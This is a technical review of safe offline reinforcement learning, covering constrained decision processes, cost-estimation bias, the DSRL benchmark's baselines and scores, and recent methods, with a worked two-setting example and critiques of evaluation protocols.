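# Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning and Newly Collected Data: Evaluation and Baselines

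## Learning a safe policy from logged data, and what counts as new data

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a sequence of decisions from the rewards that follow them. At each step, the program observes a state, such as the position of a robot arm or a patient's blood pressure, takes an action, receives a numerical reward and arrives in a new state. A policy is the rule that maps states to actions or to probabilities of actions. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward. Most methods do this by trial and error, repeatedly running the latest policy, recording what happens and adjusting the policy.

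Trial and error is less suitable for learning a policy in a hospital than in a video game. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes the alternative, in which the algorithm learns from a fixed dataset of past states, actions, rewards and next states, and nobody runs the new policy until training has finished. The dataset comes from another policy, called the behaviour policy, which may be a human operator, an old controller or a mixture of several. Safe offline reinforcement learning also requires the finished policy to keep some measured harm under a stated limit.

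### Reward, cost and the limit

The usual formal model is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, credit to Eitan Altman's work of 1999. It is an ordinary decision problem with one extra number at each step, the cost. The cost might be 1 when a robot touches an obstacle and 0 otherwise. Write R(π) for the expected total reward per episode under a policy π, C(π) for the expected total cost, and d for the cost limit. The problem is then:

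maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

*Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this per-episode form. Many other papers discount, multiplying the cost at each later step by a further factor γ slightly below 1. The choice can determine whether a policy meets a cost limit. A cost of 0.2 at each of 100 steps adds up to 20, but with γ = 0.99 the discounted sum is only about 12.7, so the policy would meet a limit of 15 only if costs are discounted.

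The limit also applies to an average. With a limit of 5, a policy may incur no cost in 95 episodes and then a cost of 100 in each of the next five. Xu, Zhan and Zhu (2021), in *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, call this a soft constraint, whereas a hard constraint forbids a violation at any step. Most of the safe offline learning work discussed here uses soft constraints.

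To compare policies that nobody has run, the learner needs value functions. The cost value Qc(s, a) is the expected total cost of taking action a in state s and following π from then on. Training adjusts it towards the cost recorded at this step plus the current estimate for the next step:

Qc(s, a) ← c + γ Qc(s′, a′), where s′ is the next state in the log and a′ is the action that π would take there

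A second function, Qr, does the same for reward. The component that holds such an estimate is known as a critic.

The common way to handle the limit is to fold it into the objective with a Lagrange multiplier λ ≥ 0, a weight on cost against reward:

L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ (C(π) − d)

For a fixed λ this is plain reinforcement learning with the reward r − λc in place of r. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) exploits exactly that, and plugs existing offline algorithms into the inner step. The outer step then moves the multiplier, with step size η:

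λ ← max(0, λ + η (C(π) − d))

If cost exceeds the limit, λ rises and the next policy update puts more weight on cost; if cost is below the limit, λ falls. Kushwaha and colleagues describe λ as a price. *CSPO* (2026), which uses the same update, notes that λ reacts slowly because it accumulates violations over the iterations. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, compared the update to a controller that responds only to the running total of past errors, so cost overshoots the limit and then oscillates around it. Xu and colleagues point out that this does no direct harm offline, because training touches no real system. It matters again once a policy continues learning from data it collects itself.

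### Why a log is not enough

A policy that improves on the log has to do something that the log mostly does not contain, which Levine and colleagues call a counterfactual query. The policy then meets states and actions that differ from those in the training data, a mismatch called distribution shift. Levine and colleagues illustrate how quickly this can cause mistakes with a result from imitation learning, in which the learner is even given the correct action for every state in the log. If it errs on a fraction ε of such states, the best possible bound on its mistakes over H steps grows as H²ε, because one mistake can lead to unfamiliar states where it makes more. If the learner is also given the correct actions for the states that its own policy visits, the bound grows only as Hε. With 100 steps and a 1% error rate, the two bounds are 100 mistakes and one, up to a constant factor.

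The update above gives value estimates a further weakness. The action a′ comes from the new policy and may be out-of-distribution, meaning that the log rarely or never contains it in that state. The value of such an action has to be extrapolated. Because training searches for actions with high estimated reward value, it tends to find those that the extrapolation overestimated. An online learner would try the action, get a worse result than estimated and correct the estimate. Xu and colleagues stress that an offline learner cannot make this correction.

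The standard remedy is to keep the learned policy π close to the behaviour policy πβ, which collected the data. Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization*, do this by adding a second constraint, D(π ‖ πβ) ≤ ε, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) gives the same general form for methods that limit expected cost. Guo and colleagues also prove an upper bound on how much the cost of a policy that meets this constraint can exceed that of the behaviour policy, but the bound is very loose. With a discount factor γ of 0.99 and a divergence of only 0.01, its leading term is about 1,400 times the largest single-step cost, while the total discounted cost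 can never exceed 100 times that figure.

The two constraints can also conflict. If the behaviour policy was unsafe, staying close to it can mean breaking the cost limit. According to Xu and colleagues, discarding the unsafe part of the log does not solve this, because doing so often removes high-reward transitions too. Their method instead raises the estimated cost of out-of-distribution actions above the limit, so that the learner treats them as unsafe.

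### Why an error in cost does more harm

Suppose two policies would earn rewards of 10 and 8, and the learner underestimates both by 5. It still picks the better one. Now suppose their costs are 22 and 18, the limit is 20, and the learner underestimates both costs by 5. Both policies appear to meet the limit, so the learner picks the first for its higher reward, even though its true cost exceeds the limit.

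*Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) argues that reward estimates only have to rank the actions correctly, whereas the update to the multiplier λ compares estimated cost with an absolute threshold. If the estimate falls on the wrong side of that threshold, λ moves in the wrong direction and misdirects every later policy update. Reward has no equivalent threshold, so if every reward estimate were double its true value, λ would settle at twice its proper value and the policy would be the same.

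*Safe Reinforcement Learning From Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation* (2022) reports that bias in the cost critic prevented its method from learning safe policies. The problem was fixed by setting λ from the real cost of each training episode. An offline learner cannot use this fix because it does not run episodes during training.

The errors are also biased towards underestimating cost, because minimising over noisy estimates favours those that happen to be too low, even if the noise averages to zero. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) compared the critics' estimates with average costs over 1,000 fresh episodes during training for two well-known methods, and found consistent underestimation across several environments. Wu and colleagues had found the same with 100 episodes per check for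 a Lagrangian version of soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm that reuses old data. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) still lists underestimated cost as the main reason such methods violate their constraints. All of these learners could interact with their environment. The bias is probably at least as bad without interaction, though these measurements do not test that.

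An error in the cost estimate matters only if it moves the estimate across the limit. If a policy's true cost is 3 and the limit is 20, an error of 5 still leaves the policy correctly judged safe. To be cautious, Wu and colleagues replace the cost estimate with an upper confidence bound, which is the average of several critics plus a margin for their disagreement. They acknowledge that this excludes some safe policies.

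### A log with two actions

Consider a machine with one state and two settings, A and B, that runs in episodes of 100 steps. Setting A gives a reward of 1 per step and never incurs a cost. Setting B gives a reward of 2 per step and incurs a cost of 1 with probability 0.2 at each step. The cost limit is 5 per episode.

Someone who knew these numbers would use B in a quarter of the steps, giving an expected cost of exactly 5 and a reward of 125. The matching multiplier is 5, which makes the two settings tie because 2 − 5 × 0.2 = 1.

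The learner has only a log of 1,000 steps, 990 with A and 10 with B. The chance that none of the ten B steps incurred a cost is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If none did, the learner estimates the cost of B as zero, λ falls to zero and the trained policy always uses B. Its expected cost is then 20 per episode, four times the limit, and more training on the same log cannot reveal the mistake.

Less extreme logs can also lead to an unsafe policy. With probability 27%, the log contains exactly one cost from B. The learner then estimates a rate of 0.1 and uses B in half the steps, for a true cost of 10. Altogether, about 38% of such logs produce a policy that breaks the limit. Overestimating the rate does much less harm. After three costs in ten, the learner uses B in a sixth of the steps and earns about 117 instead of 125.

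The estimate of B's cost is unbiased here, since its average over all possible logs is 0.2. The harm comes from using the estimate to choose a setting. If the machine had ten settings like B, each with ten steps in the log, there would be a 68% chance that at least one appeared to have zero cost, and the learner would pick it.

Limiting how far the learned policy can diverge from the logged behavior helps reduce the cost, but it can also rule out the best policy. In the log where B appears to have no cost, a learner with a divergence limit of 1 would use B in about 36% of the steps, for a cost of about 7, which is above the allowed 5. A limit of 0.5 lowers the cost to about 4.4, but it excludes the best policy, which has a divergence of 0.6. Choosing 0.6 in advance would require knowing the probability that is missing from the log.

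Trying B resolves the uncertainty quickly. It takes five trials on average to see the first cost, and the chance of seeing none in twenty trials is only about 1%. A full episode of B estimates its cost per trial, 0.2, with a standard error of 0.04. But each trial adds 0.2 to the expected cost, so twenty trials incur 4 in expectation and the full episode incurs 20. Halving the error again takes four times as many trials and incurs four times the cost. This is the collection cost, the harm done while collecting data, and it is separate from the cost of the resulting policy.

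Real logs may be worse than this one for learning a safe policy. Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester (2019), in *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, expect safety violations to be very rare in the logs of working systems. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) addresses the extreme case, in which the log contains no unsafe samples and the learner must rely on a separate description of the constraint.

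### What "new data" can mean

Kushwaha and colleagues define the goal of safe reinforcement learning as satisfying the constraints during both training and deployment. An offline method automatically satisfies them during training because it takes no actions in the environment. New data can remove this advantage, depending on its source. The term "new data" covers six different situations.

| Situation | Who collects | Does the learner train on it? | When must safety hold? |
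|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation rollouts of a frozen policy | The finished policy | No | During the rollouts, if they take place on a real system |
| Retraining on a different log | Another behaviour policy, beforehand | Yes | Once the retrained policy goes into use |
| Fine-tuning on self-collected data | The current policy, which changes as it learns | Yes, as the data arrives | From the first online step onwards |
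| Active collection | A policy picked because its data should be informative | Yes | During collection, which seeks out poorly known actions, and afterwards |
| Repeated deployment rounds | One fixed policy per round | Yes, between rounds | Throughout each round, with no update until it ends |
| A changed environment | The policy already in use | Sometimes | From the moment of the change |

An evaluation rollout is an episode run only to measure a policy. *Safe Reinforcement Learning From Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation* states that its evaluation episodes play no part in learning. Evaluation is harder to separate from learning when someone runs ten candidate policies and keeps the best, because the new data then influences which policy is chosen even though no policy is trained on it. Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026), in *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, therefore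 count evaluation and further training against a single interaction budget, a cap on the number of new transitions. On a physical machine, rollouts also carry a safety risk. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues note that real systems have no separate environment for evaluation.

A different log could completely fix the two-action example. If a sister plant had already run B for 500 steps, its log would provide a good estimate, and that plant would already have incurred the cost of about 100. Successful retraining on such a log shows that a method can use better data, but not what it would do if it had to gather that data itself.

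The learner starts to incur cost during fine-tuning, also called offline-to-online learning. The simplest version is a warm start, which begins online training from the unmodified offline policy and value estimates. In the example, the misled policy would begin by using B all the time and would incur cost until updates from the new data corrected it. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026), a survey, warns that thin coverage in the log can make early online behaviour overly cautious, and that aggressive exploration of regions the log misses can be unsafe. However, a small amount of self-collected data may be enough. *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (2025) found that adding about 10% self-collected data to a fixed dataset was often enough to match an agent that had gathered its own data throughout. The study measured task score and the error of the learned model of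 the environment, but not the cost incurred while collecting the data.

Active collection would mean deliberately scheduling those twenty trials of B, because B is the setting with the least data in the log. A related method from Bozkurt and colleagues chooses which of several offline policies to run and fine-tune next, based on an optimistic forecast of each policy's future reward.

Deployment rounds restrict how often the policy may change. In *Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Model-Based Offline Optimization*, Matsushima, Furuta and colleagues (2020) count the distinct policies a method uses to collect data, separately from the number of transitions. Offline learning counts as a single deployment, while ordinary online methods can use a million. *Sample-Efficiency in Multi-Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2023) treats the same range as learning from K batches, with offline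 learning at K = 1. With fewer rounds, an engineer has fewer new policies to check, but a bad policy stays in place longer. A round of ten episodes with B always on would have an expected cost of 200 before the first correction.

A changed environment differs from the other cases because the old data was accurate when recorded. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues give the example of a pump that loses efficiency with wear. If B's cost probability drifts from 0.2 to 0.4, the policy that was optimal at a cost of 5 now incurs a cost of 10, and retraining on the old log would only reproduce the outdated estimate.

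These distinctions matter for reading the literature because every simulator score of an offline policy already uses new data of the first kind. Evaluators freeze the policy, run it for new episodes and average the reward and cost. A good score is evidence that the policy copes with the states it meets outside the log, but not that the method can learn from the new episodes, because the learner never trains on them. In the two-action example, evaluation would correctly show that the misled policy incurs a cost of about 20 against a limit of 5, but the policy would incur the same expected cost in the next episode.

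## Benchmarks with a fixed dataset

Much of the evidence about safe offline methods comes from one kind of experiment, in which every method trains on the same public log and researchers then run each policy in the simulator that produced the log. The standard collection of logs is DSRL (Datasets for Safe Reinforcement Learning). *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes the collection and compares seven methods on it. The preprint of the same name (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) has the same results for each task but summarises them differently.

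### The DSRL datasets

DSRL covers 38 tasks in three simulators. Safety Gymnasium supplies 21, such as steering a robot to a goal around obstacles or running forward without breaking a speed limit. BulletSafetyGym supplies eight with shorter episodes, in which a robot runs between two boundaries or circles inside a safe zone. The other nine come from MetaDrive, a driving simulator in which a car incurs cost by colliding, leaving the road or speeding. The datasets contain over 75,000 trajectories, each the record of one episode.

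To produce the datasets, Liu and colleagues trained several online safe learning algorithms on each task while gradually raising or lowering the cost limit, and recorded the episodes. They kept the policies' randomness above a minimum level so that behaviour would stay varied. They then plotted every trajectory's total cost against its total reward and deleted redundant trajectories from the crowded parts of the plot.

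The resulting logs contain behaviour ranging from cautious to reckless. In one Safety Gym task, CarCircle2, recorded costs reach 400 per episode, while the limits used for testing are 20, 40 and 80. Few operators of a real system would have a log with so many violations, so DSRL contains unusually many examples of the kind that mattered most for the two-setting machine. Liu and colleagues also supply filters that thin, skew or corrupt the datasets, but their main results use the full versions.

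### Scores and protocol

The benchmark has two scores. With R(π), C(π) and d as before, they are:

normalised reward = (R(π) − r_min) / (r_max − r_min)

normalised cost = C(π) / d

Here r_min and r_max are the lowest and highest episode rewards recorded for the task. The cost formula includes a small constant only when the limit is zero. A normalised cost of 1 means the policy is exactly at its limit. Normalised reward is above 1 if a policy does better than the best recorded episode, and below 0 if it does worse than the worst.

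Liu and colleagues test each method at cost limits of 10, 20 and 40 in BulletSafetyGym and MetaDrive, and 20, 40 and 80 in Safety Gym. They train with three random seeds per limit and run each final policy for 20 episodes, so each published score is an average over 180 episodes. These episodes usually come from nine different policies, because all but one of the methods need retraining for each limit. A method counts as safe on a task if its average normalised cost is below 1. Liu and colleagues also used simulator episodes to tune the methods' settings, so the results are not purely offline.

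### The standard baselines

The simplest baseline is behaviour cloning, which uses supervised learning to predict the logged action from the logged state. BC-All trains on the whole log and ignores both reward and cost. BC-Safe trains only on trajectories whose total cost is within the limit. BC-Safe has no cost critic, so the estimation errors described earlier cannot affect it.

BC-Safe can still learn an unsafe policy from episodes that were safe by luck. Suppose the log of the two-setting machine came from a policy that used B in 50 of every 100 steps. The policy's expected cost is 10, but about 5% of its episodes would cost 5 or less by chance. BC-Safe would keep only those episodes and learn to use B about half the time, which has an expected cost of twice the limit. Liu and colleagues describe the same kind of luck in their data. In the Goal tasks, a random layout sometimes leaves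 a clear path to the goal, so an episode earns a high reward at no cost regardless of the policy.

The Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT) also imitates the log. It is a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, and it reads a sequence of recent steps. Each step includes a state, an action and two labels: the reward and the cost still to come in that logged episode. After training, the user enters a target reward and the cost limit as starting labels, and the model outputs the actions that went with such labels in the log. One trained model can therefore serve several limits. Su, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that few logged trajectories have a total cost close to the limit, so the model has few examples to imitate when it receives the limit as a label. The user also has to guess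 a reward target that is achievable within the limit, and too ambitious a target can push the policy out of distribution.

BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag adapt two older offline algorithms that were designed only to maximise reward. BCQ learns a generative model of the behaviour policy and allows only small changes to the actions it generates. BEAR penalises the distance between the learned and logged distributions of actions. The DSRL versions add a Lagrange multiplier, updated with the controller from Stooke and colleagues. In Xu and colleagues' own version of BEAR-Lag, the multipliers for cost and for distance from the logged actions rose alternately, and their penalties outweighed the reward. Their BCQ-Lag did better, but its learning curves oscillated for a similar reason.

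For each logged state and action, COptiDICE estimates the ratio between how often a good policy within the cost limit would visit that pair and how often the pair appears in the log. It then reweights the log by these ratios and derives a policy from it, rather than searching for high-value actions.

The last baseline is Constraints Penalized Q-learning (CPQ), the method of Xu and colleagues that treats out-of-distribution actions as unsafe. It works as follows:

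1. A neural network called a conditional variational autoencoder learns to compress logged state–action pairs into codes that roughly follow a standard normal distribution. When the policy proposes an action whose code differs from that distribution by more than a set threshold, CPQ flags the action as out-of-distribution.
2. The cost critic minimises the average of (Qc(s, a) − target)² over the log, minus α times the average of Qc over flagged actions. The first term is the usual fit to the data and the second pushes up the estimated cost of flagged actions. The weight α stops growing once their estimated cost exceeds 1.5 times the limit.
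3. The reward critic uses the update Qr(s, a) ← r + γ · 1[Qc(s′, a′) ≤ d] · Qr(s′, a′). The bracketed term is 1 if the estimated cost is within the limit and 0 otherwise, so an action that looks unsafe contributes no future reward.
4. The policy maximises 1[Qc(s, a) ≤ d] · Qr(s, a).

CPQ does not use a Lagrange multiplier on cost in its policy update. When it raises cost estimates for actions outside the data, it also raises them for ordinary actions near the edge of the data, and Xu and colleagues found that the usual Lagrangian update worked badly with these estimates. CPQ instead treats an unsafe action as worth zero, which is pessimistic only if rewards are never negative, as Xu and colleagues assume.

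CPQ's result depends heavily on the threshold in the first step. On the two-setting machine, B makes up 1% of the log. If CPQ flags B, the policy uses only A, which is safe and earns 100 instead of the possible 125. If CPQ does not flag B, and the ten logged uses of B happened to incur no cost, the policy uses B all the time because CPQ has no other protection.

Xu and colleagues tested CPQ on three simulated robots, with motor torque as the cost. Half of each dataset came from a safe policy and half from an unsafe one. CPQ got higher reward than BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag while staying within the cost limit, but it did much worse on DSRL.

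### The original results

These are the averages that Liu and colleagues published in 2024, with normalised reward first and normalised cost second.

| Method | Safety Gym (21 tasks) | BulletSafetyGym (8) | MetaDrive (9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC-All | 0.46 / 3.03 | 0.64 / 3.36 | 0.42 / 2.06 |
| BC-Safe | 0.34 / 0.75 | 0.52 / 0.82 | 0.18 / 0.58 |
| CDT | 0.54 / 1.06 | 0.68 / 1.04 | 0.42 / 0.80 |
| BCQ-Lag | 0.50 / 3.29 | 0.74 / 3.11 | 0.54 / 2.05 |
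| BEAR-Lag | 0.39 / 2.70 | 0.48 / 3.80 | 0.02 / 0.39 |
| CPQ | 0.27 / 2.79 | 0.33 / 1.12 | −0.06 / 0.06 |
| COptiDICE | 0.37 / 2.65 | 0.55 / 2.55 | 0.58 / 2.77 |

Only BC-Safe, which involves no reinforcement learning, averages below the cost limit in all three simulators. It is under the limit on 31 of the 38 tasks, compared with 21 for CDT and 20 for CPQ. Nine of CPQ's 20 are the MetaDrive tasks, which are hard to call successes because its cost is close to zero but its reward is lower than that of any recorded episode.

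Liu and colleagues describe CDT as more balanced, with generally higher rewards than BC-Safe while maintaining safety. CDT's rewards are generally higher, but by their own criterion it is unsafe on 17 tasks, most of them in Safety Gym.

The 2023 preprint reports different averages for Safety Gym, which later papers may quote. BC-Safe has a reward of 0.27 and a cost of 0.60, while CPQ has a reward of 0.36 and a cost of 3.15. These averages cover only 15 tasks that the researchers chose as representative. CPQ earns more reward than BC-Safe on those 15 tasks, but less when averaged over all 21. Omitting AntVelocity alone, where CPQ scores −1.01, is enough to reverse the order. CPQ is far over the cost limit in both cases, but the reversal is a good reason not to read much into small differences between suite averages.

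Liu and colleagues attribute the Q-learning methods' erratic results to cost estimates that are sometimes too low and sometimes too high. CPQ seems to make both errors. On CarButton2, a Safety Gym task, its average cost is 12.5 times the limit, while on AntVelocity it incurs no cost and earns less reward than the worst recorded episode. Xu and colleagues had already noticed that CPQ sometimes flags actions that are well represented in the log, which makes it more cautious than necessary. This may have happened in MetaDrive, though the benchmark did not test it.

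They also suspect that long episodes make the problem harder. The Circle tasks are defined almost identically in two of the simulators, yet CPQ's normalised cost for the car is 0.33 in BulletSafetyGym, where episodes last 300 steps, and 2.29 and 2.69 in the two Safety Gym versions, where they last 500. However, the cost limits and datasets also differ, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of episode length.

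### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Newer methods do considerably better than these baselines, though not always under the same protocol.

Boundary-to-Region (B2R), from Su and colleagues, keeps the basic design of CDT and changes the data. It first discards every trajectory above the cost limit, as BC-Safe does. It then relabels the remaining ones so that they all start with the limit as their cost still to come:

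new label at step t = old label at step t + (d − total cost of the trajectory)

With a limit of 20, a trajectory with a total cost of 5 now goes from 20 to 15 instead of from 5 to 0. At deployment the user enters 20, and the model can imitate every safe trajectory in the log rather than only the few with a total cost of about 20. The third change encodes the order of the steps differently. B2R is in effect BC-Safe with a reward target, so lucky trajectories can presumably mislead it too.

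Su and colleagues follow the DSRL protocol, with three limits, three seeds and 20 episodes on all 38 tasks, so the results are directly comparable. B2R stays under the limit on 35 tasks. In Safety Gym, its average reward is moderately higher than BC-Safe's (0.42 against 0.34) at about the same cost (0.73 against 0.75). Two of the three tasks where B2R exceeds the limit are the car's Circle tasks in Safety Gym, where its cost is 2.14 and 1.90 times the limit. Every other method in their comparison also exceeds the limit on both, though BC-Safe comes closer to it than B2R on the easier task, at 1.38 times the limit.

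Most of the baseline figures in that comparison match the DSRL results exactly, so they appear to have been copied rather than rerun. This is common practice and saves a lot of computing time, but it can introduce small errors. For example, the BCQ-Lag figures for the DroneRun task are the ones that DSRL reports for BEAR-Lag.

Su and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the probability that an episode stays within the limit, assuming that the model predicts costs accurately enough. The bound is weak for long episodes, so the evidence for B2R is its benchmark score rather than the theorem. For example, with a limit of 20, a maximum cost of 1 per step, perfect prediction and a safety margin as large as the limit, the guaranteed probability over 1,000 steps is only 18%.

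*Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* instead changes how the Lagrange multiplier λ is chosen. Its method, O3SRL, runs an ordinary offline algorithm on a modified reward, r − λ(c − (1 − γ)d). Updating λ in the usual way would require estimating the policy's cost from logged data in every round, and errors in those estimates can accumulate. O3SRL avoids these estimates by choosing among a few fixed values of λ, five in the main experiments. It treats the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several options and observes only the result of that pick. Each round updates the policy ten times with one value of λ. If the modified reward is high, O3SRL makes that value less likely in later rounds, because the aim is to find the λ that lowers the modified reward most. For a policy that exceeds the cost limit, this is a large λ,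 so large values become more likely.

The paper proves that a version of this procedure converges, but the guarantee applies to the average over all rounds. Storing every policy would take too much memory, so the implementation returns only the last one.

In the experiments, O3SRL is the only one of nine methods below the limit on all eight BulletSafetyGym tasks. Its average reward over the eight is about 0.51 and its average cost about 0.16. The reward is not comparable to CDT's 0.68 in the table above, because O3SRL had a cost limit of 5 and the table averages over limits of 10, 20 and 40. The limit has a large effect even on a single method. BC-Safe exceeds the limit on two of the eight tasks under the DSRL protocol and on seven at a limit of 5. This is partly because the cost is divided by the limit, so a policy with a cost of 8 per episode scores 0.8 at a limit of 10 and 1.6 at a limit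 of 5. A tighter limit also leaves BC-Safe with fewer trajectories to clone.

*LexiSafe* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) puts safety strictly before reward. It builds on implicit Q-learning, an offline algorithm that trains its critics only on logged actions and so never needs to estimate the value of unfamiliar ones. In the first phase, the policy imitates logged actions, giving more weight to those with a lower safety cost than expected. In the second, the same network gives more weight to those with a higher reward than expected. A second version handles several costs in order of importance. For example, a car might have to avoid collisions first, then obey traffic rules, then consider comfort.

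The second phase could undo the first, because it retrains the same network for reward. Yang and colleagues therefore keep a cost penalty in the second phase, which they can adjust with a Lagrange multiplier. The ordering is less strict in practice than in the definition, and the method still relies on the kind of mechanism that caused problems in earlier methods. Yang and colleagues report fewer violations and better task performance than constrained baselines on DSRL tasks.

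### How much a score can establish

A fixed dataset makes comparisons fair in one important respect, because no method can score higher by collecting better data. If BC-Safe matches a complicated method on the same dataset, that is good evidence that the added complexity helps little on that dataset.

A policy's safety is harder to establish, because DSRL averages normalised costs across limits, which can hide a violation at one of them. For example, a method with expected costs of 15, 10 and 20 at limits of 10, 20 and 40 has normalised costs of 1.5, 0.5 and 0.5. These average 0.83, so it counts as safe under the benchmark although it exceeds the strictest limit by 50%. The strictest limit usually matters most in dangerous applications. Reporting each limit separately would solve this with no extra work.

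Averaging over seeds has the same problem. For O3SRL on DroneRun, *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports a mean normalised cost of 0.68 with a standard deviation of 1.18 over three seeds. Costs cannot be negative, so these figures are possible only if two seeds had almost no cost and the third was at about twice the limit. Training the method once would therefore have had about a one in three chance of producing the policy that exceeds the limit.

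Testing a policy for only a few episodes can also miss frequent violations. Suppose an engineer runs one policy for 20 episodes and none exceeds the limit. If the true probability of a violation in each episode is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)²⁰. Setting that chance to 5% gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or about 14%. So at 95% confidence, 20 clean episodes are still compatible with a policy that breaks the limit in about one episode in seven. The engineer would need 299 clean episodes to lower this bound to 1%.

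Pooling all 180 episodes used to compute a DSRL score would give a bound of about 1.7%, but that bound would apply only to the average of the nine policies, not to the single policy a user will deploy.

The constraint applies to expected cost, so a violation in a single episode does not necessarily breach it. But expected cost is also hard to estimate from small samples. A policy that incurs a cost of 100 in one episode out of ten and nothing otherwise has an expected cost of 10, twice the limit in the O3SRL experiments, yet 20 evaluation episodes would show no cost at all 12% of the time. Real scores can be just as uncertain. The benchmark lists BC-Safe as safe on AntCircle, where its average normalised cost is 0.96 with a standard deviation of 2.67 over 180 episodes. Even if these episodes were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 0.57 to 1.35, which is too wide to establish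 whether the method meets the limit.

These scores also don't measure how well a method would learn from its own episodes. Liu and colleagues list few-shot online adaptation (adjusting safely to a new environment from a handful of samples) as an open problem. The O3SRL paper likewise leaves the extension from offline to online learning to future work.

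## Tests that change the dataset, the cost limit or the environment

Researchers can imitate new conditions without letting a method collect its own episodes. They can alter the log, set a cost limit at test time that training did not use, or change the simulator after the log is collected.

### Thinning, skewing and mislabelling the log

The three DSRL filters from Liu and colleagues change the training data but not the test simulator. Scoring uses the same r_min and r_max for filtered and full datasets, so the results are comparable.

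One filter removes some of the data from the dataset. When Liu and colleagues restored more of it, most methods produced policies with lower costs. BCQ-Lag and CPQ were noticeably sensitive to the amount of data, while CDT performed well even with little data. The cost critic may explain this difference, since BCQ-Lag and CPQ rely on one and CDT does not. However, BEAR-Lag also has a cost critic, and Liu and colleagues do not single it out as sensitive to the amount of data.

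Another filter removes trajectories from chosen regions of reward and cost. Liu and colleagues call a dataset tempting if the higher-reward trajectories have been removed from the lower half of the cost range. The remaining high-reward trajectories then mostly have high cost, as might happen if an operator always pushed a machine hard. A low-reward dataset is made by removing the high-reward trajectories from the upper half of the cost range. In BulletSafetyGym, training on the tempting datasets usually produced policies with high reward and high cost, while training on the low-reward datasets tended to reduce cost.

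The last filter adds outliers. It takes 1%, 5% or 10% of the high-cost trajectories and relabels them as having low cost and high reward. Several methods got much worse, and CPQ in Safety Gym both lost reward and incurred more cost. (The supplement to the preprint contains a corrected version of the plot in its main text.)

A few outliers can make up a large part of a method's training data. If a log has 100 safe trajectories and 900 high-cost ones, relabelling 5% of the high-cost ones as safe adds 45 trajectories to the safe set, and 31% of BC-Safe's training data then shows dangerous behaviour. CDT is vulnerable for a different reason: the false labels pair high reward with low cost, which is the combination its users ask for.

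### Cost limits chosen after training

A new cost limit is a milder change, because everything in the log remains true. Most methods would still need retraining to meet it.

*Constraint-Conditioned Actor-Critic for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Guo, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) introduces constraint-conditioned actor-critic (CCAC), which gives the policy and both critics the remaining cost budget κ as an extra input. In the logged data, κ is the cost incurred over the rest of the trajectory, as in CDT.

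A generative network then produces additional state–action pairs for a given budget, and a classifier learns to recognise pairs that would exceed it. In the classifier's training labels, a logged pair counts as over budget if the rest of its trajectory cost more than the budget. The cost critic fits the log as usual, but its average estimate for over-budget pairs must stay above a set threshold. The policy then maximises estimated reward while keeping estimated cost within κ. Guo, Zhou and colleagues call over-budget pairs "out-of-distribution", although the log may contain many of them.

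These labels can attribute a cost to the wrong action. Suppose an episode on the two-setting machine begins with A and later uses B fifty times, at a total cost of 10. The first step is then labelled as over a budget of 5, although A never incurs a cost.

Guo, Zhou and colleagues report that CCAC clearly outperforms earlier methods on DSRL. In their slides, they add that it adapts to unseen limits and to limits that change over time, and they list three kinds of task, Run, Circle and Velocity. *Decoupled Guidance Diffusion for Adaptive Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests CCAC on all 38 DSRL tasks at a limit of 10, and finds that it does much worse outside those three kinds. CCAC is within the limit on 20 tasks, but nine of these are MetaDrive tasks where its reward is below that of any recorded episode. It is within the limit on only two of the twelve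 Goal, Button and Push tasks, and on CarButton2 its cost is 35 times the limit. Chen and colleagues were comparing CCAC with their own method, so they may have tuned CCAC less carefully than its designers would.

Their own method is Safe Decoupled Guidance Diffusion (SDGD). A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into realistic samples, here short trajectories, by removing the noise in many small steps. SDGD computes the direction of each step as follows:

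direction = (1 + w) · s(τ, l) − w · s(τ, no limit) + ρ · ∇R(τ)

Here τ is the noisy trajectory, s(τ, l) is the direction the model predicts for cost limit l, and s(τ, no limit) is the direction it predicts without a limit. The weight w amplifies the difference between these two predictions. The last term, with weight ρ, moves the trajectory towards higher predicted reward. The system executes the first few steps of the finished trajectory and then plans again.

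The reward term can counteract the cost limit if high reward and high cost occur together in the logged data. Chen and colleagues therefore train the reward predictor with a large penalty on any trajectory that incurs a cost in those first few steps. Without the penalty, stronger reward guidance pushed costs above the limit. When they swapped the two mechanisms, using the gradient for cost and conditioning for reward, costs exceeded the limit on every task they tried.

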